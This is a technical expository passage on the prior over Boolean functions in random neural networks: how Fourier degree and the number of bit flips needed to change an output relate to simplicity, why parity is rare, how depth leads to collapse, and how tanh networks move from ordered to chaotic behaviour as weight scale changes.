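Low degree and low Lempel-Ziv complexity are different properties. An advantage of degree is that it doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. The seven functions that copy one bit all have degree 1, although their LZ scores are either 21 or 28. The two properties also differ for a table with eight 1s in irregular places, which has 77 per cent of its weight at degree 0 no matter how long a description of those places would be.

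Parity shows the opposite mismatch. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a function with its weight at high degree can still be simple in another sense, as parity is. Yet *The Eigenlearning Framework* shows that parity is hard to learn by regression with any rotation-invariant kernel, a class that includes the kernels of fully connected networks. Degree is therefore closer to a measure of how hard a function is for these kernels to learn than of how long its description is.

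*Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) used degree to choose training tasks for small recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another. Most of its 10,000 five-neuron networks could not exactly compute most of the 2,000 functions first drawn uniformly at random. The researchers then calculated the degree and total sensitivity of all 4.3 billion functions of five bits to sample across both measures. Calculating these measures for every function is not feasible for six bits.

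Degree also depends on how often each input occurs. The Fourier expansion here gives all inputs equal weight, so each bit averages zero. If the bits instead average m, the natural building blocks are the deviations x₁ − m and x₂ − m, and the product becomes

x₁x₂ = m² + m(x₁ − m) + m(x₂ − m) + (x₁ − m)(x₂ − m).

It now has a constant part and two parts of degree 1. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) uses this effect. If the average of each bit is drawn at random, any function of a fixed number k of the n bits can be learned from roughly n² examples, whereas the number needed can grow as n^(k−1) when inputs are evenly distributed.

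## How many input bits must change to change the output

A function's Fourier weights determine how often a single flipped bit changes its output, averaged over all inputs. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, instead started from one input and asked how many of its bits must change before a random network gives it the other label. They proved two results for very wide ReLU networks with normally distributed constants and input bits of −1 and 1. For a large number of bits n:

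- The nearest input with the other label is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away.
- Flipping randomly chosen bits one after another changes the label after an average number of flips that grows in proportion to n.

For a function drawn uniformly at random, the minimum number of bit flips needed to change the output averages about one, and the number needed when bits are flipped at random averages about two. Each of the n inputs one flip away has the other label with probability one half, so the chance that none of them does is only 2^(−n). In a walk of random flips, each step reaches the other label with probability one half, so reaching it takes two steps on average.

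For 1,000-bit inputs, ln n is 6.9 and the first formula gives √(1000/43.4) = 4.8, or about five flips. If the nearest input with a different output is five flips away, all 41.6 billion strings within four flips have the same output. The distance shrinks as a share of the input as n grows. Five flips are 0.5 per cent of 1,000 bits, but for a million bits the formula gives 107 flips, about 0.01 per cent.

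### The effect of one flip

A heuristic argument explains both results. Let g(x) be the network's output before the cut-off, scaled to have variance 1. The scaling doesn't change any labels. If x and y differ in r bits, the correlation between g(x) and g(y) is a function of c = 1 − 2r/n, as with the kernel earlier. Let s be the slope of this function at c = 1.

One flip lowers c from 1 to 1 − 2/n, which lowers the correlation by about 2s/n. The difference between two variables of variance 1 has a variance of twice one minus their correlation, so

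variance of the change in g from one flip ≈ 4s/n.

One flip therefore changes the output by an amount of order 1/√n. For ReLU networks of any depth, s is 1 if there are no threshold terms and less than 1 if there are. (For large n, s is also the average Fourier degree of the output, weighted by variance.)

If successive random flips change the output independently, the total change after h flips has variance 4sh/n. This equals the variance of the output when h = n/(4s). For ReLU, that is at least n/4 flips, or 250 for a 1,000-bit input.

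Reaching the nearest input with a different output means flipping the best bit at each step instead of a random one. The largest of n independent normal variables is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the best flip moves the output towards zero by about √(8s ln n/n). An output of typical size then reaches zero after √(n/(8s ln n)) flips. With s = 1, the coefficient of √(n/ln n) in this estimate is 1/√8, or 0.354, while the theorem gives 1/√(2π), or 0.399.

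### The proofs

To prove the first theorem, De Palma and colleagues counted differing inputs at each distance. Take an input whose output is z, with z positive. There are (n choose h) inputs h flips away, and each has a negative output with a probability of roughly exp(−nz²/(8sh)). For small h the expected number of differing inputs, the product of the two, is close to zero. It becomes enormous once h passes

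h* = (z/2) √(n/(s ln n)).

The average absolute value of z is √(2/π), and substituting it gives the formula in the theorem. An expected number near zero proves that inputs closer than h* with a different output are rare, which supports the theorem's "at least". A large expected number is weaker evidence that a typical network has such an input at distance h*, because a few unusual networks could account for most of the total.

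The distance h* is proportional to the magnitude of the output, so inputs with outputs near zero are very close to inputs with the other label. These inputs dominate some averages. Flipping a random bit changes the label with probability 2/(π√n), which is about 2 per cent for 1,000 bits. An input of that length therefore has on average 20 inputs with the other label one flip away, even though most have none. Araya and colleagues summarise the theorem as saying that the expected number of inputs with the other label at a given short distance goes to zero. That is true for any fixed nonzero z, but the average over all inputs grows with n.

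The proof of the second theorem uses a walk of random flips that never repeats a bit. The outputs along this walk behave like values of a single random function of the fraction of bits flipped so far, and this function is the same for every n. It is continuous with probability 1, so it cannot jump across zero, and the average fraction of bits that must be flipped to reach zero is therefore positive. The proof doesn't determine this average. The figure of n/4 comes only from the heuristic argument.

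### Experiments

De Palma and colleagues tested both results on networks with two hidden layers, each as wide as the input, and no threshold terms. Each point in their plots is an average over 1,000 random networks, each tested on one random input. The distance to the nearest input with a different label grew as √(n/ln n), with a measured prefactor of 0.405, 1.5 per cent above the predicted 0.399. Random flips changed the label after about n/3 steps on average, somewhat more than the heuristic estimate of n/4.

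Checking every input within even a few flips soon becomes too slow, so the paper mostly uses a greedy search that repeatedly flips the bit that moves the output furthest towards zero. This can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. For 50, 100 and 150 bits, the paper also uses an exhaustive search, with the following results. The average counts "5 or more" as 5, so it is a lower limit.

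| Bits | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 or more | Average | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45.4% | 28.0% | 14.6% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 38.3% | 27.1% | 15.9% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 150 | 29.1% | 26.3% | 17.9% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The greedy search gave similar percentages. The two searches must agree on which inputs need only one flip to change the output, so the gaps of up to 2.5 percentage points in the one-flip column come from using separate random samples.

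The averages exceed the formula by about half a flip. Rounding may explain most of this, since actual distances are whole numbers and the formula's values usually aren't. The closely matching prefactor seems to describe how the distance grows with n better than it describes the average at these small sizes. The distances also vary widely, and even on 150 bits, flipping one well-chosen bit changes the label of 29 per cent of inputs.

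### Parity

Parity is the standard example of a function that is simple to describe but very improbable. Its truth table, with inputs in numerical order, is the beginning of the Thue–Morse word. *The periodic complexity function of the Thue-Morse word* (2021) defines symbol i of this word as 0 if i has an even number of 1s in binary, and as 1 otherwise. Starting with 0 and repeatedly appending a copy with the 0s and 1s swapped produces the table: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001. Only the number of repetitions depends on n.

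De Palma and colleagues concluded that parity's probability is exponentially small in n. Flipping any single bit changes parity's output, whereas in a typical random network most long inputs need several flips before the output changes. Description length alone therefore doesn't determine the prior, since it would make parity one of the most probable functions.

Parity is not the only simple function that can be exponentially improbable. A perceptron with 0/1 inputs and no threshold term computes the constant 0 with probability 2^(−n). The Fourier expansion shows that parity is much rarer than this in wide ReLU networks. If a network computes parity or its negation, multiplying g(x) by the product of all the bits gives either |g(x)| for every input or −|g(x)| for every input. The coefficient of the highest-degree term is therefore equal in size to the average of |g(x)|. No coefficient can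 be larger than that average, so the highest-degree term, which is normally tiny, must be at least as large as every other term.

In the seven-bit ReLU network whose eigenvalues were listed earlier, the constant term has a typical size of 0.92, each of the seven degree-1 terms has a typical size of 0.14, and the degree-7 term has a typical size of less than 0.01. The coefficients are independent normal variables, so with these sizes the degree-7 term exceeds all the others at most a few times in a trillion. By the same argument, parity's probability falls at least as fast as roughly 2^(−n²/2) as n grows, and soon becomes far smaller than 2^(−n).

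Parity is rare even though a small network can compute it. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) constructs a network with one hidden layer of four ReLU neurons that computes the parity of three bits from their sum. Its rarity also depends on the architecture. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), about 1 in 30,000 randomly drawn LSTMs computed parity, compared with less than 1 in two billion functions drawn uniformly. (Parity is also a standard hard case for training by gradient descent, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes.)

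The prior of a wide ReLU network therefore does not depend on description length alone. The distance to the nearest input with a different output is also an incomplete measure of simplicity. De Palma and colleagues state that all functions for which this distance is large have low Kolmogorov complexity, but "low" can only mean low compared with the 2^n bits of a full truth table. For example, suppose a truth table for 1,000 input bits is all 0s except for 2^500 randomly placed 1s. A typical input is about 110 bit flips from the nearest input that outputs 1, but specifying the positions of the 1s takes more than 2^500 bits.

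### Conditions on the theorems

Both theorems concern averages over random networks, so neither gives the probability of any particular function. Two functions with the same typical distances can have very different prior probabilities.

The first theorem also applies only to long inputs. For seven bits its formula gives 0.76 flips, which is impossible because changing the output takes at least one flip, and the value first exceeds 1 at 19 bits. The theorem therefore cannot explain the seven-bit sampling results, although the strong correlation between outputs on similar inputs, which underlies the theorem, is also present at seven bits. De Palma and colleagues found good agreement with the √(n/ln n) growth from about 100 bits.

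*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020), a later paper by the same researchers, replaced the large-n limit with a guarantee for every n. It also allowed real-valued inputs and convolutional layers, and found the same √n growth up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee is very conservative at practical sizes. For a fully connected network, n must exceed about 1.2 million before it guarantees a 50% chance that no single flip changes an input's label. The researchers note that its constants are not sharp.

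The proofs also treat the hidden layers as infinitely wide. The experiments suggest that layers as wide as the input are enough for the average distances to match the infinite-width predictions, but they don't show that rare functions have their infinite-width probabilities at that width. *Large Deviation Analysis of Function Sensitivity in Random Deep Neural Networks* (2019) derives how the sensitivity of finite networks deviates from its infinite-width value.

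Other activation functions can make the distances much shorter. With tanh, some weight and threshold scales make the slope s grow exponentially with the number of layers (the chaotic regime). The distance to the nearest input with a different output still grows as √(n/ln n), but the constant factor can be exponentially small in the depth, so n may have to be very large before the growth is visible.

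The first theorem of De Palma and colleagues requires a finite slope, although they say that their theorems hold for any activation function. Neurons that output only the sign of their input, −1 or 1, make the slope infinite. For one wide hidden layer of such neurons, the same method of counting inputs with a different output gives a distance to the nearest one that grows roughly as n^(1/3) instead of √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

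Adding more layers of sign neurons further reduces the number of input bits that must change to change the output. Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, studied random networks of this kind without threshold terms. At any fixed depth, flipping a small enough fraction of the bits rarely changes the label, provided the final step that turns the last layer into a label is stable. If the depth grows without limit as n grows, then for nearly every network drawn, flipping even a tiny random fraction of the bits leaves the new label almost uncorrelated with the old one, as it does for parity. *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks* (2026) extends this result to networks with normally distributed threshold terms, for a wide range of growing depths.

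## The effect of depth in ReLU networks

Extra layers make networks of sign neurons more sensitive to their inputs, but they make wide ReLU networks less sensitive. Before training, each ReLU layer makes the outputs on different inputs more alike, so deeper networks compute functions closer to a constant, until almost every input gets the same label. Jakub and Nica (2023) call this depth degeneracy in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*.

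### How correlations grow

Without threshold terms, the ReLU correlation rule given earlier can be rewritten as

c′ = c + [√(1 − c²) − c arccos c]/π.

The added term is positive whenever c is below 1, so every layer raises the correlation. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so its activations on any two inputs have a positive average, which the two outputs of the next layer share. For two uncorrelated inputs, such as two seven-bit strings with no 1s in common, the correlation grows with depth as follows.

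| Hidden layers | Correlation | Chance of equal labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

The approach to 1 is slow. When the number of hidden layers, L, is large, the chance that the two labels differ is close to 3/L.

Depth alone does not cause this. Mingard and colleagues proved that, without activation functions or threshold terms, the number of inputs a network maps to 1 has the same distribution at every depth as for a perceptron. This is because the product of the random weight matrices is a random weight vector with the same symmetry as the perceptron's.

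### The theorem on average entropy

The same 2019 paper proved that adding an infinitely wide ReLU layer never raises the average entropy of the sampled function, for any set of inputs. Without threshold terms, this holds at every depth, and the average falls if any two inputs have a correlation below 1.

The proof starts from the rising correlations. When Gaussian outputs become more correlated, any chosen group of inputs is more likely to get the label 1 all together. Let p be the fraction of inputs mapped to 1. Adding up over all groups of k inputs shows that the average of p^k rises for every k from 2 upwards, while the average of p stays at one half by symmetry. (This leaves out the all-zeros input, whose output is always 0 without threshold terms.) Expanding the logarithms in the definition of entropy then gives

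average entropy = (2/ln 2) × [1/2 − Σ ⟨p^k⟩/(k(k − 1))],

where the sum starts at k = 2 and ⟨p^k⟩ is the average of p^k. Every term in the sum grows, so the average entropy falls. (The paper's last lemma has a sign error and concludes that entropy rises.) For the perceptron's nearly even spread of p, the formula gives the earlier figure of 0.72. If p is always 0 or 1, it gives 0.

According to the theorem, entropy still falls at every depth when threshold terms are included if σ_b is greater than 1, but only after enough layers if σ_b is smaller. The cut-off of 1 doesn't hold for every set of inputs. For example, with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b = 2, an input x with |x|²/n = 2 and a second input ten times as long in the same direction have a correlation of 0.77 for a perceptron but 0.71 with one hidden layer. Their labels therefore differ more often with the hidden layer, and the average entropy rises.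 This can happen only when inputs have different lengths. If the bits are −1 and 1, all inputs have the same length, and every layer raises every correlation that is below 1, whatever σ_b is.

### Experiments with different numbers of layers

Mingard and colleagues also sampled finite networks with seven inputs and hidden layers of 64 neurons. With bits of 0 and 1, the perceptron has a uniform distribution over the number of inputs mapped to 1. Adding ReLU layers raised the two ends of this distribution and left the middle fairly flat, even after eight layers. As the number of layers grew, the probability of each extreme approached one half. Strictly, without threshold terms, the upper extreme is the OR of all the bits. With bits of −1 and 1, a few layers were enough to produce a similar distribution, even though the perceptron always maps half of the inputs to 1.

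In an earlier experiment, depth had a less uniform effect. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a million networks at each of five depths, with 0, 1, 2, 5 and 8 hidden layers of 40 neurons, and plotted the distribution of Lempel-Ziv complexity. Complex functions became more common from the perceptron to the network with two hidden layers, but the distribution shifted towards lower complexity beyond two layers.

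They attribute the initial rise to expressivity, since a perceptron can't compute most complex functions. The earlier infinite-width table for functions of two bits supports this explanation when extended to more layers. The bits are again 0 and 1, and there are no threshold terms.

| Hidden layers | constant 0, OR | x₁, x₂, "x₁ and not x₂", "x₂ and not x₁" | AND, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 |
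| 1 | 0.287 | 0.099 | 0.0145 |
| 2 | 0.312 | 0.084 | 0.0206 |
| 6 | 0.366 | 0.054 | 0.0253 |
| 10 | 0.395 | 0.041 | 0.0237 |
| 100 | 0.480 | 0.007 | 0.0062 |

The constant 0 becomes more probable with every layer. The probability of XOR also rises at first, peaks at six layers and then slowly declines. The theorem and the 2018 runs are therefore compatible, because a deeper network can be more likely to compute a constant and also more likely to compute a function that a shallow network rarely or never produces.

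### The best depth for a given degree

The Fourier expansion shows how depth can make a ReLU network's output closer to constant while raising the average degree of the part that varies. For long inputs of −1 and 1 and no threshold terms, the average degree of a wide network's output, weighted by variance, is exactly 1 at any depth. The share of the variance at degree 0 grows from 32 per cent with one hidden layer to 60 per cent with three and 87 per cent with ten, so the rest must move to higher degrees to keep the average at 1. The average degree of the non-constant part is about 1.5 with one hidden layer, 2.5 with three and 7.8 with ten.

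Each degree then has its largest share at a different depth. In the same limit, the share of degree 1 is largest in the perceptron, that of degree 2 with one hidden layer, and that of degree 3 with three. The shares of degree 3 are 0, 2.9, 3.6 and 3.4 per cent with one to four hidden layers.

Yang and Salman found this pattern numerically for 128-bit inputs, with 1 to 128 hidden layers and degrees up to 8. Higher degrees reached their largest share at greater depths, and adding layers beyond that depth reduced the share. Their detailed plots use the neural tangent kernel, but they report a similar pattern for the kernel of the untrained network.

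For networks trained on polynomials, the depth with the lowest error on new inputs also increased with the degree. At higher degrees, however, the error was large at every depth and varied too much to identify a best depth. Networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR10 also had a best depth. These results are evidence against the idea that more depth always helps with complex functions.

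### Narrow networks

The correlations in the table are calculated for networks of infinite width. Jakub and Nica derived formulas for finite ReLU networks that include random fluctuations between neurons. Their predictions of how fast the angle between two inputs shrinks differ qualitatively from those of the infinite-width calculation.

A rough calculation explains the difference. In an infinitely wide network, each layer reduces a small angle θ between two inputs by a fraction of about θ/(3π), so the angle shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller. In a network with N neurons per layer, two inputs that are already close activate almost the same neurons, and the random weights reduce the angle by a further fraction of about 1/N on average. This further fraction stays the same as the angle shrinks, so the angle shrinks exponentially once the number of layers exceeds the width. For eight layers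 of 64 neurons, the correction is only about 12 per cent, so infinite-width theory should describe pairs of inputs in the seven-bit experiments fairly well.

A different failure occurs if the width stays fixed while the depth grows without limit. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) considers a ReLU network with no threshold terms and w neurons in each layer. If a layer has any nonzero activations, each neuron in the next layer receives a negative total with probability one half and outputs 0. All w neurons output 0 with probability 2^(−w), and every later layer then outputs only zeros. The probability that this happens somewhere in the network approaches 1 as layers are added.

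With five neurons per layer, an input has a 50% chance of being lost in this way within 22 layers. With 64 neurons, reaching the same chance would take around 10^19 layers, so the failure is irrelevant to the experiments above. It also has a different limit from the collapse in wide networks. If the width goes to infinity first, a collapsed network is equally likely to give all inputs either label, whereas if the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, the network computes the constant 0 with probability 1, because an output of exactly zero is not above the cut-off.

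### What limits the collapse

*Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance* (2023), a workshop paper that follows up on *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, uses a network's layer widths to predict the angle between two inputs at the last layer. Networks with very small predicted angles tended to perform worse after training, and their results were less consistent.

Threshold terms can prevent the activations in a narrow network from all becoming zero, because a positive threshold term can activate a neuron even when all its inputs are zero. In a wide network, however, they usually make the correlation between activations for different inputs approach 1 faster, because each neuron adds the same constant for every input. With bits of −1 and 1 and σ_w = σ_b = 1, each layer at least halves the gap between the correlation and 1. After ten layers, the correlation for two inputs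 that differ in half their bits is within 0.0005 of 1, compared with 0.13 without threshold terms.

Batch normalisation counteracts the collapse. For each neuron, it subtracts the average over a batch of inputs and divides by the standard deviation. If the batch contains all 128 inputs and the final number is normalised too, the network can't compute a constant, because some outputs must be above zero and others below. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Luther and Seung arguing that batch normalisation makes ReLU networks less likely to compute constant functions. They suggest this could help explain why batch normalisation improves generalisation on data with balanced classes, but leave its effect on the prior for future work.

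The kernel calculation suggests that normalisation might make very deep networks lose much of their preference for low degrees, as well as avoid constant functions. If the inputs are long strings of −1s and 1s and the batch contains all of them, subtracting the average removes the correlation of 1/π that each ReLU layer gives to unrelated inputs. Rescaling the result multiplies the average Fourier degree by π/(π − 1), or about 1.47, at every layer. Ten layers would raise it from 1 to about 46.

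Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the collapse but don't reverse it. If the input and output have equal variance, the new correlation is the average of the old one and the one an ordinary ReLU layer would produce, so each layer has half its usual effect. If the output's variance is scaled down in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers, the total effect stays bounded, and two uncorrelated inputs reach a correlation of only about 0.25 however deep the network is.

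### Random logic networks

Collapse with depth also occurs in networks without weights. Fink, in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, studied layers of k nodes in which each node computes a uniformly random Boolean function of all k nodes below it. With a single node, the prior over functions is uniform. Each additional layer replaces the k inputs with k random functions of them. This is equivalent to filling a new truth table with 2^k entries drawn at random, with replacement, from the old one. The proportion of 1s drifts randomly until the table is all 0s or all 1s, which later draws cannot change.

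For k = 2, the probability of the constant 0 rises from 6.3 per cent with a single node to 16.6, 24.9 and 31.2 per cent with one, two and three additional levels. Over the same range, the probability of XOR falls from 6.3 to 4.1, 3.0 and 2.3 per cent. For larger k, added depth first makes the distribution over the number of 1s almost flat except at its two ends, much like the perceptron's. The constants start to dominate only at around 2^k levels.

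Fink describes the result as an exponential bias towards simple functions, but his measure of simplicity depends only on the number of 1s in the truth table. A function's probability also depends only on that number, so copying one bit is exactly as likely as XOR. In the ReLU network with two hidden layers described above, copying a bit is four times as likely as XOR. Random logic networks therefore reproduce the bias towards low entropy but not the differences in probability among functions with the same entropy. This result depends on how the gates are arranged. For large random trees of AND and OR gates, Berchenko cites a theorem that gives each function a minimum probability, which depends on the size of the smallest tree that computes it.

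*Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (2020) compares how widely the prior spreads over functions in neural networks and logic circuits. The spread shrinks with every layer in ReLU networks and in circuits of AND gates. In the paper's examples, the prior at infinite depth is either concentrated on a single function or uniform over some or all functions. Tanh networks can move towards a uniform prior, and Pakman and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that such a shift weakens the simplicity bias and harms generalization.

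## The effect of weight variance and the ordered-to-chaotic transition

In a wide ReLU network, depth nearly always makes the outputs on different inputs more alike. In a tanh network, depth can make them less alike if the random weights are large enough. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) calculated the boundary between these two behaviours. In the ordered phase, any two inputs become indistinguishable in a deep enough network, while in the chaotic phase even inputs that start out close together end up almost unrelated. Researchers can therefore weaken a tanh network's preference for simple functions by increasing the weight scale σ_w, without changing the architecture.

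### How a small difference grows or shrinks

Poole and colleagues draw each weight with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the layer below, and each threshold term with variance σ_b². Let h be the number a neuron receives before its activation function, and q the variance of h. From one layer to the next,

q′ = σ_w² E[tanh²(√q z)] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard normal variable. This is the kernel recursion from earlier, applied to a single input. For tanh, q settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers.

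Now take a second input so close to the first that each neuron's h changes only by a small amount u. The neuron's activation changes by about φ′(h)u, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The next layer adds up these changes with random weights, so the variance of the new change is σ_w² times the average of φ′(h)²u². Each layer therefore multiplies the squared difference by

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

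Small differences shrink if χ₁ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, so the transition lies where χ₁ = 1. Larger weights raise χ₁ by amplifying differences directly, but they also lower it by pushing more neurons onto the flat parts of tanh, where the slope is close to zero. The first effect is stronger, so χ₁ increases as the weights get larger.

Here are the results of the calculation for one setting on each side.

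| | σ_w = 1, σ_b = 0.1 | σ_w = 8, σ_b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| q* | 0.078 | 58 |
| Average squared slope | 0.88 | 0.070 |
| χ₁ | 0.88 | 4.5 |
| Correlation between two inputs at infinite depth | 1 | 0.036 |
| Correlation between 1110000 and 1101000 after ten layers | 0.85 | 0.055 |
| Chance that these two inputs get the same label | 82% | 52% |

With the smaller weights, a typical h is about 0.28 in size. Tanh is almost a straight line there, with an average squared slope of 0.88, and χ₁ is also 0.88 because σ_w² is 1. With the larger weights, a typical h is about 7.6 in size, so most neurons output almost exactly −1 or 1. Only the few with h near zero respond to a small change, so the average squared slope is only 0.070, but multiplying it by σ_w² = 64 gives a χ₁ of 4.5. The two inputs in the table start with a correlation of about two thirds in both networks.

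The threshold terms keep the chaotic limit above zero. Poole and colleagues describe the limit as a balance between these terms, which make inputs more alike, and the weights and nonlinearity, which separate them.

### The depth at which a network settles

The transition is sharp only at infinite depth. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that the correlation between two inputs approaches its limit exponentially, with a characteristic depth measured in layers. In the ordered phase this depth is −1/ln χ₁, about 7.6 layers for the setting in the left column. In the right column, correlations approach 0.036 with a characteristic depth of about 2.7 layers. The characteristic depth becomes infinite where χ₁ = 1. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) reports that the gap between the correlation and 1 then shrinks only in proportion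 to one over the number of layers.

An ordered network of moderate depth can therefore still compute a wide variety of functions. After ten layers at σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 0.1, the two example inputs get different labels 18 per cent of the time. A network several hundred layers deep would almost always compute a constant function.

In tanh networks without threshold terms, the transition is at σ_w = 1, and below it the network shrinks every input towards zero, so q* is zero. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also notes this exception. Differences between inputs shrink, but the outputs shrink just as fast, and a label depends only on the output's sign. Since tanh is nearly linear close to zero, the later layers hardly change the correlations. With very small weights the whole network is nearly linear, so its prior over functions is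 close to a perceptron's. Therefore, χ₁ < 1 does not mean that these networks compute constant functions.

### Why ReLU networks barely respond

Multiplying the input of a ReLU neuron by a positive number a multiplies its output by a. If a network has L hidden layers and no threshold terms, multiplying every weight by a therefore multiplies the final output by a^(L+1). The output keeps its sign on every input, so the network computes the same Boolean function. This holds for each network at any width, so P(f) is exactly the same for every σ_w.

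The formula for χ₁ can be misleading for ReLU networks. Half of a ReLU neuron's inputs are negative on average, so the average squared slope is 1/2 and χ₁ = σ_w²/2, which exceeds 1 when σ_w is above √2. Differences between inputs then grow from layer to layer, but the outputs grow by the same factor, so the correlation doesn't fall.

Threshold terms break this invariance. Multiplying all the weights by a and leaving the threshold terms alone has the same effect on the labels as keeping the weights and dividing the threshold terms of layer l by a^l. Changing the weight scale of a ReLU network can therefore only change how much its threshold terms matter. Since ReLU layers raise correlations even without threshold terms, large weights cannot make the network chaotic.

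### Sampling tanh networks across the transition

Because of this insensitivity, nobody could change a network's simplicity bias to test whether simple priors explain generalization, and some other property might have been responsible for the good results. Mingard and colleagues addressed this in their 2025 paper by using the ten-layer tanh networks from their repeat of the seven-bit count, in which σ_w ranged from 1 to 8.

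The preprint of that paper, by Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, gives σ_b as a tenth of σ_w in its methods and as a fifth in several captions. With the larger value, χ₁ is about 0.78 at σ_w = 1 and 4.4 at σ_w = 8, so the two ends of the range are on opposite sides of the transition either way. (These figures assume that the weight variance is σ_w² divided by the layer width, as in Poole and colleagues' calculation.)

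Only the σ_w = 1 prior resembled the ReLU prior. As σ_w rose, the rank curve moved away from the 1/rank line. With ten layers and σ_w = 4 or 8, no function appeared more than once in 10^8 draws, so no function can have a probability much above 10^−8. Under the 1/rank law, the most common function would have appeared roughly a million times. Adding layers at a large σ_w weakened the bias further.

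### Total probability at each level of complexity

A sample in which every function appears once says almost nothing about which functions are more probable. But it can still measure the total probability of a large group of functions, because every draw that lands in the group counts. Mingard and colleagues therefore grouped functions by Lempel-Ziv complexity and defined

P(K) = Σ P(f), summed over all functions f with complexity K.

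P(K), the probability of drawing a function of complexity K, depends on how many functions have that complexity and how probable each one is. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so under a uniform prior nearly all the probability falls on complex functions. For an ideal compressor, half of all truth tables have the maximum complexity, a quarter are one bit simpler, and so on.

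Suppose that P(f) falls as 2^(−aK), where a is the slope in the exponential relation. Multiplying by the number of functions gives

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

If a = 1, the two factors cancel and P(K) is flat, so a random network is as likely to compute a function of complexity 30 as one of complexity 100. Small departures from a = 1 change P(K) greatly. At a = 0.9, P(K) doubles every ten bits, so functions of complexity 120 have about a thousand times the total probability of functions of complexity 20. Each simple function is still much more probable than each complex one, but a random draw would seldom produce a simple function.

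Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 but rose steeply with K at σ_w = 8, where nearly all the sampled functions were complex. After training, the σ_w = 8 networks generalized worse on simple targets. The preprint reports the same contrast between the priors when complexity is measured by entropy or Boolean expression complexity instead of the LZ score.

The cancellation is only approximate because LZ complexity gives the most complex functions scores that are too high. The highest score among 10^8 uniformly drawn tables was 179, although an ideal compressor would need only about 128 bits for any of them. The number of functions therefore cannot double with every unit of the LZ score up to the top of the scale.

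A flat P(K) also describes only the total probability at each complexity K, so some simple functions can still be very rare. In 10^8 draws from networks with five-bit inputs, Mingard and colleagues never saw the truth table that repeats 1001 eight times. This function has a low LZ score and is easy to describe in words, since it returns 1 when the last two bits are equal.

The same pattern appeared in a larger network. Mingard and colleagues drew 20,000 random networks with ten hidden layers of 200 neurons and recorded how each labelled 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, here the share of images with a differently labelled point nearby. Raising σ_w from 1 to 2 made complex labellings much more probable. The effect is therefore not limited to seven-bit inputs, although the critical sample ratio is a cruder measure and nobody can count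 how many labellings have each value.

### The bias that remains at σ_w = 8

Even at σ_w = 8, the prior is far from uniform. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, whose probability is 2^−128. Each constant function would then have a probability of about 3 × 10^−14, so a sample of 10^8 draws would almost certainly contain neither.

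The estimate is an extrapolation. According to the preprint, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the measured P(K), extended it to the lowest complexity, and divided by the number of functions there. Smaller networks give it some support. With five input bits there are only 4.3 billion functions, and a uniform prior would produce a given constant function about 0.02 times in 10^8 draws. But Mingard and colleagues found the constant functions in their five-bit sample at σ_w = 8, and P(K) clearly rose exponentially.

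The infinite-width calculation also gives each constant function a probability close to the extrapolated figure. With σ_b = 0.8, typical pairs of inputs have a correlation of about 0.05 after ten layers, and treating all pairs as equally correlated gives a probability near 10^−13. This estimate depends heavily on the threshold terms. With σ_b = 1.6, it rises to about 10^−7, and the constant functions would probably have appeared more than once in the sample.

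A correlation of 0.05 has such a large effect because a constant function requires all 128 labels to agree, and the correlation for each pair of inputs makes agreement slightly more likely. Much of that correlation comes from the threshold terms. The infinite-depth value of 0.036 alone would make the constant functions about 10^23 times as probable as the average function.

When every pair of inputs has the same correlation, P(f) depends only on the number of 1s in the truth table, not on their order. A table of 0101… is then no more likely than an irregular table with 64 ones. After ten layers, pairs of similar inputs are still slightly more correlated than other pairs, so some preference among functions with equal entropy should remain, but it should be far weaker than the preference for constants. The factor of 10^25 therefore mostly reflects a bias towards low entropy.

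The estimate corresponds to an average slope a of roughly 0.7 over the full range of complexity, since 10^25 is about 2^83 and an ideal scale runs from about 7 to 128 bits. Each extra bit of complexity makes an individual function less probable by a factor of about 1.6, but the number of functions doubles. The prior therefore almost never produces one of the simplest functions, even though each is 25 orders of magnitude more probable than one of the most complex.

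### White noise from deep erf networks

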